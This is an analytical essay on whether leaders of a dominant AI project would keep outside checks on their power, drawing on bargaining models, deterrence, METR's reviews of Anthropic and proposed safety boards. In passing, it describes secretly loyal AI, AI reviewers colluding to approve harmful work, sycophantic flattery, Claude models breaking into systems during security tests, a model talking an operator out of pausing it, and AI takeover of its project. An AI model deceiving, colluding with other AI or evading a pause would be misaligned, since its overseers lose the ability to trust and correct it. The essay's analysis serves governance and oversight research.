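Some goodwill from the project can make needless halts more likely. In one set of simulated futures, people halted unnecessarily in 65% of cases when the stronger side didn't care about them at all and in 86% when it cared a fair amount. The rate was higher because a stronger side that cared a fair amount offered good terms at first, which gave people more to lose. The needless halts disappeared only when the stronger side cared about almost nothing except people's welfare or could commit to later terms.

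Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly signal, which are expensive actions the United States might take to try to persuade its rivals of its good intentions. Suppose overpowering its rivals would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive state, and each signal reduces its payoff by 50. The figures are invented, but the payoffs follow their model.

| Kind of cost | Example | Payoff from keeping the promise | Payoff from breaking it |
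|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a penalty for breaking the promise | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | 0 | 950 |
| Sunk cost: an expense that comes before the promise matters | Money already spent on making AI follow its rules | −50 | 950 |
| Instalment cost: an expense that continues whatever the state does | Further yearly spending on the same research | −50 | 950 |
| Reducible cost: a deposit the state recovers if it behaves | AI chips in another country's hands | 0 | 950 |

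An aggressive state always breaks its promise. Sunk and instalment costs can't change this, since the state bears them whether or not it keeps the promise, and they don't reveal its intentions either. If a preventive war would mean a loss of 200 for each side, a peaceful state would spend up to 200 on a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive state would spend up to 1,200, because it would also gain the chance to overpower everyone later. Any signal costly enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the peaceful one.

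Tying hands and reducible costs can work in principle, because the state is penalized only if it breaks its promise. But in the example the penalty would have to reach 1,000, and Patell and Guest doubt that public opinion could impose one that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a hostile country, particularly if they gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be strong enough to impose a penalty.

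A deposit looks more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States could put many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked someone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Since the United States could use the chips the whole time, it wouldn't need to ask for them back, and there would be no date after which it could safely break its word.

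It might still take the chips back by force, although the host could make this harder by destroying them as soon as an attack began. The power shift problem also applies to the deposit, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. A government about to rule the world seems unlikely to hold back for fear of losing the original Declaration of Independence, but a deposit that grew with the economy could in theory keep pace with the temptation.

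Intentions can change as well as power, because new leaders take over or because the old ones change their minds once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In their model, a rival holds back from a preventive war only if the chance of such a change is no higher than the loss it would suffer from the war divided by the loss it would suffer if the dominant state turned on it.

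For example, if the rival would lose 100 from war and 1,000 from subjugation, it will tolerate up to a 10% risk of subjugation. A 2% chance each year adds up to more than that over six years. A state that expected to be dominant for a century would have to convince its rivals that almost none of its future governments would be tempted to subjugate them, and it would be hard to design a constitution that could assure them of this.

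Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure whether dominance will arrive, or expect it to be brief, because a weaker promise may then be enough. The wish to be admired could also restrain even a dominant state a little, but in the table it would have to outweigh a gain of 1,000. A much weaker wish would be enough if the leaders had little to gain from overpowering anyone, and the main replies to the sceptics start from that possibility.

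### If harming people gains nothing

A project that no longer needs people may also have little reason to hurt them. Mohseni attributes this reply to Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), which proposes legal rights for AI systems with goals of their own. Barnett's example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it had roughly human abilities, theft or violence would risk getting it shut down, whereas owning property and trading would let it make paperclips openly. He argues that good laws could give the vast majority of such systems no strong reason to harm anyone.

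This part of the argument relies on punishment, which a dominant project wouldn't fear. A commenter on the essay objected that people would have less and less to offer, and that war against them would become less and less risky. By the commenter's logic, if the terms of a peaceful settlement depended on what each side could do to the other, those terms would get steadily worse for people, until the AI systems might offer them nothing except a painless death.

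The reply is stronger when the project has no use for what people own. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing when bargaining fails if the stronger side can get everything it wants without taking anything from them. This holds even though the project neither needs them nor cares about them. A project that ran on solar power in space might have no interest in Belgium's farmland.

This protects people only if the project does not come to want their land, energy or raw materials. It could ruin them without violence by outbidding them for electricity. The leaders must also not fear what independent people might do later, such as building a rival AI. And some rulers enjoy power over others for its own sake, so the reply works better for an AI that wants paperclips than for a human leader who wants obedience.

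It also does little to preserve checks on the project itself. If the leaders have no use for what other people own, they lose almost nothing by leaving those people alone, but they could lose a great deal by letting them veto the project's decisions. A dominant project might therefore let every country keep its parliament and territory but give none of them any say over what the project did elsewhere.

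### If the leaders can have enough

Sharing becomes a small sacrifice if the project's goals are satiable, meaning that beyond some point more resources are worth little to it. Someone who owns a thousand houses, for example, may hardly notice giving one away.

Mohseni accepts much of this but points out that a low price isn't a reason to pay. A fully independent project that cares nothing for people, and has nothing to fear from them, gains nothing by giving them even a tiny share. It has to care about them at least a little. He measures this as α, the weight that the project gives to people's welfare compared with its own goal. At 0 it ignores them, and at 1 it cares about nothing else. If a fully independent project can dictate terms, people do better than before AI only if

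α > κ / (κ + s/e)

where κ is how much the project can produce from each unit of resources, s is again how productive AI makes resources in people's hands, and e is about 2.72. With s at 10, the project needs an α of about 0.73 if κ is 10, 0.96 if κ is 100, and 0.996 if κ is 1,000. The exact figures depend on how one measures output and welfare, so only the trend is meaningful. As the project finds better uses for resources, it has to care more about people before it will leave them a decent share.

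The trend disappears if s rises as fast as κ. With both at 10, 100 or 1,000, the answer is always 0.73. It also disappears if extra capability doesn't make the project value resources more. In Mohseni's simulated cases where the stronger side was very independent, had great bargaining power and could do people serious harm, the median α required was 0.98 when the value of its goals rose with its capability, and 0.51 when it didn't. Satiable goals therefore make ordinary human concern for others much more likely to be enough, but some concern is still needed.

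Most people's desire for comfort and wealth is probably satiable, but growth doesn't satisfy a leader's wish to outrank everyone, because rivals grow richer too. A leader who wants to spread a religion across the galaxy could use any amount of resources, and so could one who wants to be perfectly safe, since there is always another threat to guard against. If a project had several leaders, they would have a mixture of these motives, and those who were never satisfied would have the strongest reason to compete for control.

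Even satiable goals may not make leaders willing to accept correction. In another version of the model, people value the ability to correct the stronger side as well as their own standard of living, and no amount of extra income would make up for losing it. If the stronger side already has everything it wants and can dictate terms, people do better than before AI only if α is at least

ρ / (ρ + c)

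where c is how much weight people put on having control and ρ is the chance that they would use full control to correct the stronger side. If c is 0.2 and they would correct it only 10% of the time, α has to be at least 0.33. If they would do so 80% of the time, it has to be at least 0.8. A review board that almost never objects is easy to tolerate. One that often changes the outcome will survive only if the leaders care a lot about the people it protects, and this remains true however rich the project is.

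Mohseni's formula counts every correction as a loss to the stronger side, which is too pessimistic if the leaders sometimes make mistakes by their own standards. In that case, even leaders who cared about nobody else might keep a reviewer who often overruled them.

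## Whether a project would know that it no longer needs anyone

The sceptics' argument applies to a project that can do without other people, but its leaders would have to judge whether they had reached that point. Mohseni's model represents the project's independence as a number, but real leaders could only estimate it. If they guessed too high, they might drop a check and then find that they still needed the people it had reassured. Doubt could therefore lead them to keep a check after they no longer needed it. How long they kept it would depend on how complete the project's dominance would be, how soon it would come and how sure of it they could be.

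### What a leading project would still need

The project may stop needing human staff first, since 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says a small group could use AI workforces to seize power without any human help. Most of its other needs would probably last longer.

| What the project needs | What would end the need | How its leaders could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Its own factories, with its own supply of machines and materials | Run them for a few years without buying anything |
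| Energy | Its own power stations and fuel | Disconnect from the public grid |
| Territory | Forces that can hold its sites against any army | Fight, or see whether anyone dares to attack |
| Its government's tolerance | Control of the government, or the power to defeat it | Defy an order |
| Safety from nuclear attack | The ability to destroy or intercept every weapon | Fight a nuclear war |
| Information about the world | Its own sensors, surveys and experiments | Compare its predictions with what happens |

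A project's leaders can test fairly safely whether they can supply their own chips and energy. If their chip factory fails, they can go back to buying chips. They can't safely test whether they would survive a nuclear war or a fight with their own government, so they would have to rely on simulations where a mistake would do them the most harm.

Chips would still take a long time to replace. A project that lost its suppliers could keep using the chips it had, perhaps for years, but its rivals would go on buying new ones.

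Information is an awkward case because leaders may not know what they are missing. A project could watch every large data centre on Earth and still overlook a rival that had learned to train powerful AI in small ones.

However, leaders can drop a particular check once they no longer need the people who would object, even if they still depend on others. A project that still bought its chips from another company could probably abolish its employees' right to report problems to a regulator, because a chipmaker is unlikely to give up its biggest customer over that. Some checks could therefore disappear long before the project was dominant.

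### Whether a company could get past its government

A company's leaders would have to worry about their own government first. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published under a pseudonym in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a risk of roughly 23% that control of the future falls to a group of two dozen people or fewer. The figure takes for granted that developers build superintelligence before 2100 and solve alignment.

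Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes through the leaders of AI companies total only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and can stop it. The estimates have wide ranges and combine the author's gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings.

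The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra is more worried about companies. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observes that the leading companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If AI starts to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become so large that the only defence against the leader's AI would be that same AI. The police and the army would then have to rely on that company. If it had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be employing double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the army.

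This scenario would weaken both of the government's advantages. Officials who used the company's AI to investigate the company might not see what the company was doing, and an army that ran on that AI might not be able to stop it. But Cotra gives no probability and says the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, so her argument is compatible with a figure of 8%. The disagreement is about whether the government would act before it became dependent on the company's AI. A commenter on her essay thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies, in which case officials would decide which checks to keep.

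For now, both views give company leaders some reason for caution. If four companies shared the 8% equally, the leaders of each would have a 2% chance of ending up in control, and would be far more likely to need protection from whoever did. The leaders of a company that pulled ahead would quickly lose this reason.

Cotra also proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Such a rule might narrow the leaders' advantage and also prolong their doubt about whether they still need anyone else, because they could never be sure what their customers were doing with equally capable AI.

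### Whether AI would cancel nuclear deterrence

A government-run project doesn't have to overcome its own government, but other countries may have nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that AI could overcome those weapons with cyberattacks and better missile defence. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only a few months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.

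*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) states the conditions more carefully. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it could stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. If AI instead spread gradually through the world's economies, as industrial technology did, the leading country wouldn't necessarily gain such an advantage. Researchers haven't settled whether AI could prevent a credible threat of retaliation, as the earlier disagreement between Pimpale and the doubters showed.

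Leaders would find it hard to be sure that they could stop a nuclear attack. Suppose an enemy has 200 warheads, and the project has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the chances are independent, there is still an 87% chance that at least one gets through. If the project has a 99.99% chance of stopping each one, that falls to about 2%. In reality the chances wouldn't be independent, because a single wrong assumption about where submarines hide could let dozens of warheads through.

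The project could also be dominant in some respects but not others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", in which its rivals are at its mercy. A weapon that destroyed a country's power grid and water supply might provide subnuclear dominance without a strategic monopoly.

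Nuclear weapons may deter a project from invading the countries that have them, but they would not protect most checks, because no country would start a nuclear war to stop the project from abolishing its audit committee. If deterrence survives, the project's leaders will still have a reason to respect a few powerful states, but may have none to keep the checks that protect their own citizens.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like, and whether a project could gain one through persuasion and propaganda alone. A project's leaders therefore have no agreed way to tell that they have won. If they persuaded every other government to disarm, they would still have to wonder whether one of them had hidden weapons or might change its mind.

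Other countries would also act on their own guesses, and Patell and Guest point out that some might even risk nuclear war to stop a rival from becoming dominant. Dropping a check that protected foreigners could provoke these countries to attack, because it would suggest that the project's leaders no longer expected to need anyone's trust.

### How soon dominance could come

Nobody knows when any project could reach this position. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) quotes him but argues that people should ignore the labs' warnings because the labs have kept speeding up. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within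 a year if trends continue, but also that it might not.

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations is more cautious. He writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if bigger models keep improving at the expected rate, but that it "is not a given", and unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress. He also notes that most knowledge of what the models can do is inside the companies that build them, so a project's leaders would probably foresee its dominance before anyone else did.

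Expert forecasts have been inconsistent even within a single survey. 80,000 Hours cites one, carried out before the recent acceleration, in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. When the question was about all occupations instead, the date was 2116.

Forethought's note on world government lists "Not much" among the possible results of building AGI, because competitors might soon catch up and real-world effects might come slowly. In that case, a project that dropped a check while briefly ahead would face the same rivals, investors and courts as before, with a worse reputation.

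### How much doubt would be enough

Even a small chance that the project still needs other people can be reason enough for its leaders to keep a check. Suppose dropping the check would gain the project 1% of everything it values, but the project would lose 50% if it turned out to need other people. At a 5% chance of needing them, the expected loss is 2.5%, so the leaders keep the check, while at a 1% chance it is 0.5%, so they drop it. They are indifferent at 2%, which is the gain divided by the possible loss.

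| Gain from dropping the check | Loss if others still matter | Leaders keep it while the chance that others matter is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% |

The leaders could keep a check that takes very little from them, such as an outside audit, even if they saw only a tiny chance that they still needed someone. A veto over the project's main plans might take away 10% of what they value, and they would drop it while they still thought that chance was nearly one in five. The last row describes a mistake that the leaders could mostly repair, perhaps by apologising and paying compensation.

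The figures are invented, but they suggest that doubt could be a strong reason to keep modest checks. A 2% chance is small compared with the disagreements among people who study this subject. A leader would have to be very confident to put the total chance of a hidden rival, a surviving submarine and every other unpleasant surprise below 2%.

### The value of waiting

Leaders who keep a check this year can still drop it next year, but if they drop it too soon, they may not be able to undo the damage. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value". It can justify keeping a check even when the chance that the project still needs others is too low to justify the check on its own.

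Suppose the leaders in the example put that chance at 1%. Dropping the check now would be worth 0.5% on average, which is the 1% gain minus an expected loss of 0.5%. Now suppose they would lose 0.05% by keeping it for another year, but would then know for certain whether they need anyone. There is a 99% chance they will find that they don't, and they would then gain 0.95% overall. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.94%, nearly twice as much as dropping the check now. Waiting remains better until the chance that others matter falls to about 0.1%, a twentieth of the original threshold.

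This depends on what the leaders would learn during the year. If they learned nothing, they would lose 0.05% for no benefit. They might learn more by testing a check gradually, such as by ignoring a council's advice on a minor matter and watching how its members react, but each test would also warn the members that the leaders might ignore them again.

Waiting is riskier when the check could remove the leaders. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a board will dismiss them during the year, and that they would lose 50% of what they value if it did. In that case waiting is worth only about 0.43%, and they would do slightly better to abolish the board now. The option value argument is therefore strongest for audits and advice, and weakest for the binding checks that might stop a bad leader.

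A shrinking lead causes a similar problem. If a project is six months ahead and its rivals are catching up, its leaders may believe that they would lose their chance to seize power if they waited a year to make sure they no longer needed anyone.

### What could end the doubt

A dominant project would have the best forecasters in the world, since its AI would be far more capable than anyone else's. That AI might map every chip factory, track every submarine and simulate millions of wars. If it reported that nobody could threaten the project any longer, the leaders' doubt might fall from 30% to below 2% in an afternoon.

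A project would have some reason to doubt a forecast that it no longer needs anyone. A forecaster that is wrong 2% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 150 forecasts in a row right, so it takes a long record to show that the error rate is below 2%. No project has ever become dominant, and success at predicting elections or battles might not carry over to predicting whether one would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that AI will gain capabilities in ways that people had not considered. Some of those surprises could favor the project's enemies, although a project with much better AI would expect to make most of the discoveries itself.

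The leaders would also have to trust the AI's motives. 80,000 Hours describes how someone might secretly make an AI loyal to one person or a small group, and how hard this could be to detect. A chief executive with such an AI could have it tell the other leaders that they no longer needed the board.

Overconfidence could convince leaders, without any evidence, that they no longer need anyone. Suppose the chance that others still matter is 5%, so the leaders in the example ought to keep the check, but each of the five has a one in ten chance of wrongly deciding that the risk is negligible. If their errors are independent, the chance that the check is abolished is 41% if any one leader can abolish it, and one in 100,000 if all five have to agree. But leaders who read the same forecasts and have just won the same race are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second figure is much too low.

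The threshold describes what leaders should do to serve their own interests. A leader who misjudges the odds and drops a useful check will suffer for it later, but so will the people the check protected, and they can't make the leader more careful by explaining the calculation.

Even perfectly careful leaders would eventually drop the check if doubt were their only reason for keeping it. If they began with a 30% chance that they still needed others, and new evidence halved it every year, it would fall below 2% in the fourth year. A real need might disappear just as quickly, but outsiders could watch it shrink, for example by seeing the project build its own chip factories, whereas they can't see what its leaders believe.

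Others might be able to prolong the doubt deliberately. States hide their missile submarines so that no enemy can be confident of destroying them all. A group of smaller AI companies could similarly hide some of its computing power. But this would make it harder to confirm that they were following safety rules, and a nervous project might search for the hidden sites more aggressively.

### Stronger agents elsewhere

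Even a project that completely controlled the Earth might doubt whether it could do without everyone else. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that agents far more powerful than any human civilisation probably exist. The universe may be large enough to contain many advanced civilisations, we may be living in a simulation that someone else runs, or there may be a god. Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for whoever dominates at this scale.

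Such agents may have norms about how weaker civilisations should behave. They might be able to reward or punish us later, or they might predict our choices and treat things we care about elsewhere accordingly. Bostrom concludes that we have moral and prudential reasons for humility, and should build superintelligence that respects the host's norms. He is writing about humanity, but the same reasoning would apply to a project that ruled the world.

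*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique from early 2026, identifies five assumptions behind the argument. It must make sense to think of these agents as rational. At least some of them must be able to coordinate, they must have stable preferences about the cosmos, and some of those preferences must give us a moral or prudential reason to comply. Superintelligent AI must also be able to discover these preferences. If each assumption had a 50% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 3%.

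That is still above the 2% threshold, so a low probability isn't enough to dismiss the argument. A bigger problem is that nobody knows what the host would want. It might punish a project for abolishing a safety committee's veto, or it might prefer a capable project to act without interference. If the two are equally likely, the leaders have no reason to favour keeping the veto or abolishing it. The critique accepts that humility is sensible but calls it "practically weak" because nobody can follow norms without knowing them. It also describes civilisations that might hide, lie dormant or have no interest in what others do.

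Powerful agents may be more likely to favour restraint than domination. Bostrom compares our position to sharing a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open, when we are strong enough to close it anyway. He expects good members of a cosmic community to cooperate and respect other members' preferences. This could give a dominant project a slight reason to treat people well, but it is too speculative to outweigh a large and certain gain.

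Bostrom also acknowledges that prudential reasons of this sort may depend on ignorance and could lapse once a civilisation knows more about its situation. Gaining that knowledge might take much longer than learning whether any rival on Earth still matters. Until then, leaders who took the idea seriously might follow his suggestion to keep some resources uncommitted, but they could do that without letting anyone overrule them.

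## Whether a project can have its errors corrected without letting anyone stop it

Leaders may want to hear about their mistakes without letting anyone overrule them. If reviewers with no power can correct a project's errors as well as those with a veto, selfish leaders will keep the reviewers but remove their veto.

### When a veto adds anything to advice

Suppose a project wants to release a new model and its reviewers object. The leaders would lose 10 units of value by delaying. If the objection is sound, they would lose 1,000 by going ahead. Objections of this sort are sound 5% of the time, so the expected loss from release is 50. Sensible leaders would therefore delay as soon as they heard the objection, whether or not the reviewers had a veto.

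Now suppose the leaders are impatient and put the chance at 0.5%. They expect a loss of only 5, so they go ahead, and a veto would have saved them 40 on average. By the leaders' own standards, then, a veto helps only when they would misjudge a warning after hearing it, so they will want one only if they expect beforehand to make that mistake.

The belief that leads to a mistake can also make warnings about it look wrong. A leader who is sure the harvest has doubled will think an official who reports hunger is incompetent or disloyal. Suppose reviewers find all 20 of a project's mistakes in a year. Sixteen would each do 1 unit of harm, and the other four, which are central to the leaders' favourite plans, would each do 21. If the leaders accept every warning about the small mistakes and reject every warning about the large ones, they can truthfully say they follow 80% of the advice, but they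 avoid only 16% of the harm.

### Advisers who are both competent and loyal

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler has to choose between advisers who understand his position and advisers who won't betray him. AI might remove the need to choose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, describe an AI workforce loyal to one person, and that workforce could include loyal critics.

A project's leader could show an AI critic the project's worst weaknesses, order it to look for every flaw in a plan, and delete its records afterwards. A thousand copies could review the plan overnight. A leader with such critics would gain much less from a human review board, and would have little reason to accept one that could overrule them.

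A chief executive would still need to know whom their AI advisers were loyal to. Davidson and colleagues warn that a secretly loyal generation of AI could pass that loyalty on to the next. The chief executive would therefore have a selfish reason to let independent experts inspect the advisers. But those experts would need no power over the chief executive, who would want to act on their findings anyway.

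### Reviewers that share the project's mistakes

A reviewer that is loyal to the project can still be wrong. If the project trains its reviewers on the same data and with the same methods as the AI they review, both may miss the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

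Shared mistakes make extra reviewers much less useful. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, all three miss only one error in a thousand. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three miss about 5% of errors, and a thousand more reviewers with the same blind spot would not lower that share below 5%.

Flattery is a separate problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In its experiments, 1,604 participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. Companies have since replaced those models, and newer ones may flatter less. The participants' preference for flattery is more worrying, because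 leaders who choose advisers by how helpful they seem would tend to choose flatterers.

A project could plant errors in its own plans and reward the reviewers who find them, without giving anyone the power to stop it. That should work for the kinds of mistakes the project already understands. But it can't plant mistakes that nobody has thought of, and those may be the most dangerous ones for a project without competitors.

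A misaligned AI could also corrupt the review on purpose. If the reviewers share the hidden aims of the system they review, they may approve work they know is harmful, and their reports would look the same as honest ones. The more of its oversight a project hands to its own AI, the more its leaders depend on that AI being aligned, which is one of the things the reviewers were supposed to check.

Even honest AI reviewers can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI search of about 141,000 records for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, staff found a fourth incident in a set of relevant records that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then widened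 the search to about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found no other cases as serious.

METR had no power to order any of this. Preparing for an outsider's visit was enough to expose the gap, which is good evidence that advisory checks can catch errors, but weaker evidence that a project's own AI could replace the outsider.

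### What METR could see and what it could require

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best current example of criticism from outsiders who have no power over a project. Anthropic publishes risk reports estimating how dangerous its models are. The August 2026 report raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also disclosed that a safeguard against biological weapons had not run on some of the company's traffic for eleven months.

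Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, an argument about the safety of Claude's own family of models. The report acknowledges that models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, and may realise more often than it thinks that they are being tested, either of which would also weaken Claude's review.

METR gave an outside opinion on one section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions.

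Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. The first reason will stop applying as models improve, and it could never apply to a dominant project.

Jurkovic and colleagues could not rule out misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate" for ruling it out with confidence, and doubted that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Private access made the reviewers more critical, which is some reason to trust them. But they could not demand better evidence, require stronger monitoring or delay a model.

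A more intrusive arrangement was already under way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members. Anthropic kept the right to redact some sensitive findings.

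Anthropic soon used that right. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and describe how much its findings depended on them.

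The greater access also led to a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could only publish its opinion, whereas an evaluator with binding authority could have settled the matter by treating the threshold as crossed.

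Publishing an opinion sometimes gets an error corrected. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. After that criticism, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and promised to review it again if the changes affected METR's opinion.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an agency that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove them.

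Gyges is right that METR cannot bind Anthropic, but the corrected report and the missing records suggest that an evaluator can be useful without that power. Anthropic listened because it had customers, regulators and future investors to reassure, and because it wanted credit for being accountable. A dominant project would lose those motives, although it would still want to know about break-ins that its own search had missed.

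Someone inside a company can also have the power to call for a review and not use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk report, but it had not done so, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### How secrecy keeps mistakes in

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a project can lose outside correction by telling people less, even if it keeps all its checks. He expects that, by default, only a small group inside a company would know what its most advanced AI could do. Few alignment experts would then be able to examine it, and those few would work under the same leaders, hear the same arguments and be prone to groupthink. Scientists elsewhere who might spot a flaw in the group's reasoning would never see that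 reasoning.

Kokotajlo appeals to the leaders' own interests, since they would suffer from the flaw along with everyone else. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside scientists stand to be harmed if humanity loses control of AI, but gain much less than a company's employees do from moving fast. Cotra also argues that publishing the evidence lets people judge the evaluators. If a reviewer only announces that the risk is low, nobody can tell whether the reviewer investigated carefully or went easy on the company.

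Dominance could either weaken or strengthen the case for secrecy. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping rival developers, and a project whose rivals were too far behind to catch up would have less reason to do the same. But if its leaders believed that secrecy was keeping rivals behind, they would guard the same information more closely than any company does today.

Outsiders might also struggle to follow the work. Scientists using AI several generations behind might be unable to assess a new training method, just as most people can't check a long mathematical proof. But outsiders would still know things that the project's experts didn't. For example, a farmer could report that the seed scheduled by a planning system never arrived, even without understanding how the system works.

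### Which proposals could actually stop a project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the fullest design for review inside a single US government project. It combines several checks, which differ a great deal in what would happen if the project's leaders objected.

| Proposal | What it does | If the project's leaders object |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent process | Lets staff dispute a technical decision before a panel, anonymously if they wish | Advisory: they have to answer, but could still go ahead |
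| Internal audit | Tests whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work | Advisory: they can ignore the findings |
| Risk monitoring team | Estimates the chance of catastrophe before each new stage | Advisory: they can accept the risk |
| Emergency pause | Lets any technical worker halt a training run | Binding for about an hour, after which a longer pause needs senior approval |
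| Safety board | Approves or refuses large training runs and new uses of AI inside the project | Binding, provided that someone enforces the law behind it |

The board would get its authority from an act of Congress. Technical staff would have to convince it that a model was safe at four points: before training began, after the first phase of training, before using the model internally and before giving it wider access. Each step would need a supermajority. If the board had seven members and needed five votes, any three could stop the project.

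Hastings-Woodhouse bases these bodies on earlier ones. In 1945 four physicists advised the committee considering how the United States should use its atomic bomb, but their recommendations weren't binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board now oversees the government's nuclear weapons sites. The Department of Energy must let the board in and respond to its recommendations, but doesn't have to accept them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however, makes binding rules for nuclear power plants. The government imposed binding rules on the power industry but only advisory oversight on its own weapons sites, which is roughly what the self-interested account predicts.

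Toyota is a partial exception, because any worker on its production line may pull a cord that stops the line. Fixing a defect early is cheaper than building more defective cars, so a selfish organisation can let its most junior people halt its work. But the company's directors can restart the line, and would presumably remove the cord if workers used it to block a new model.

Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency pause resembles the cord, and leaders would have a similar reason to keep it, since it could save them from an accident. It would rarely delay them much because it soon lapses without senior approval. The board would restrict them far more. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit this by confining the board to technical safety and leaving strategy to others, but admits that the two overlap. A leader who wanted to escape the board could therefore call a dangerous training run a strategic necessity.

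### Fear of losing control of the AI

Mao survived the famine his policies caused, but a project's leaders would probably lose everything they had won, and possibly their lives, if their own AI overthrew them. Even selfish leaders therefore have a better reason to let someone stop them because of this danger than because of any other.

The project's leaders would also have reason to want more than advice. An accident might develop faster than they could meet. And if they got their advice from AI, the system they needed to stop might be the one telling them not to worry. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the person responsible for carrying out an emergency pause should have no contact with the model while on duty, so that the model can't talk them out of pausing it. Leaders who consult their AI all day can't protect themselves this way, but they can give the power to halt it to people who don't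 consult it.

Whether the leaders should accept a board that can halt the project depends on how likely the AI is to take everything from them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance is 10%, that advisory reviewers would prevent half of such takeovers, and that a board with the power to halt the project would prevent 80%. That power is then worth an extra 3% of everything the leaders value. If they value the freedom they would lose at 1%, they should accept the board. At a 1% chance of takeover, the power is worth only 0.3%, and they should refuse. The gain equals the loss when the chance is about 3.3%.

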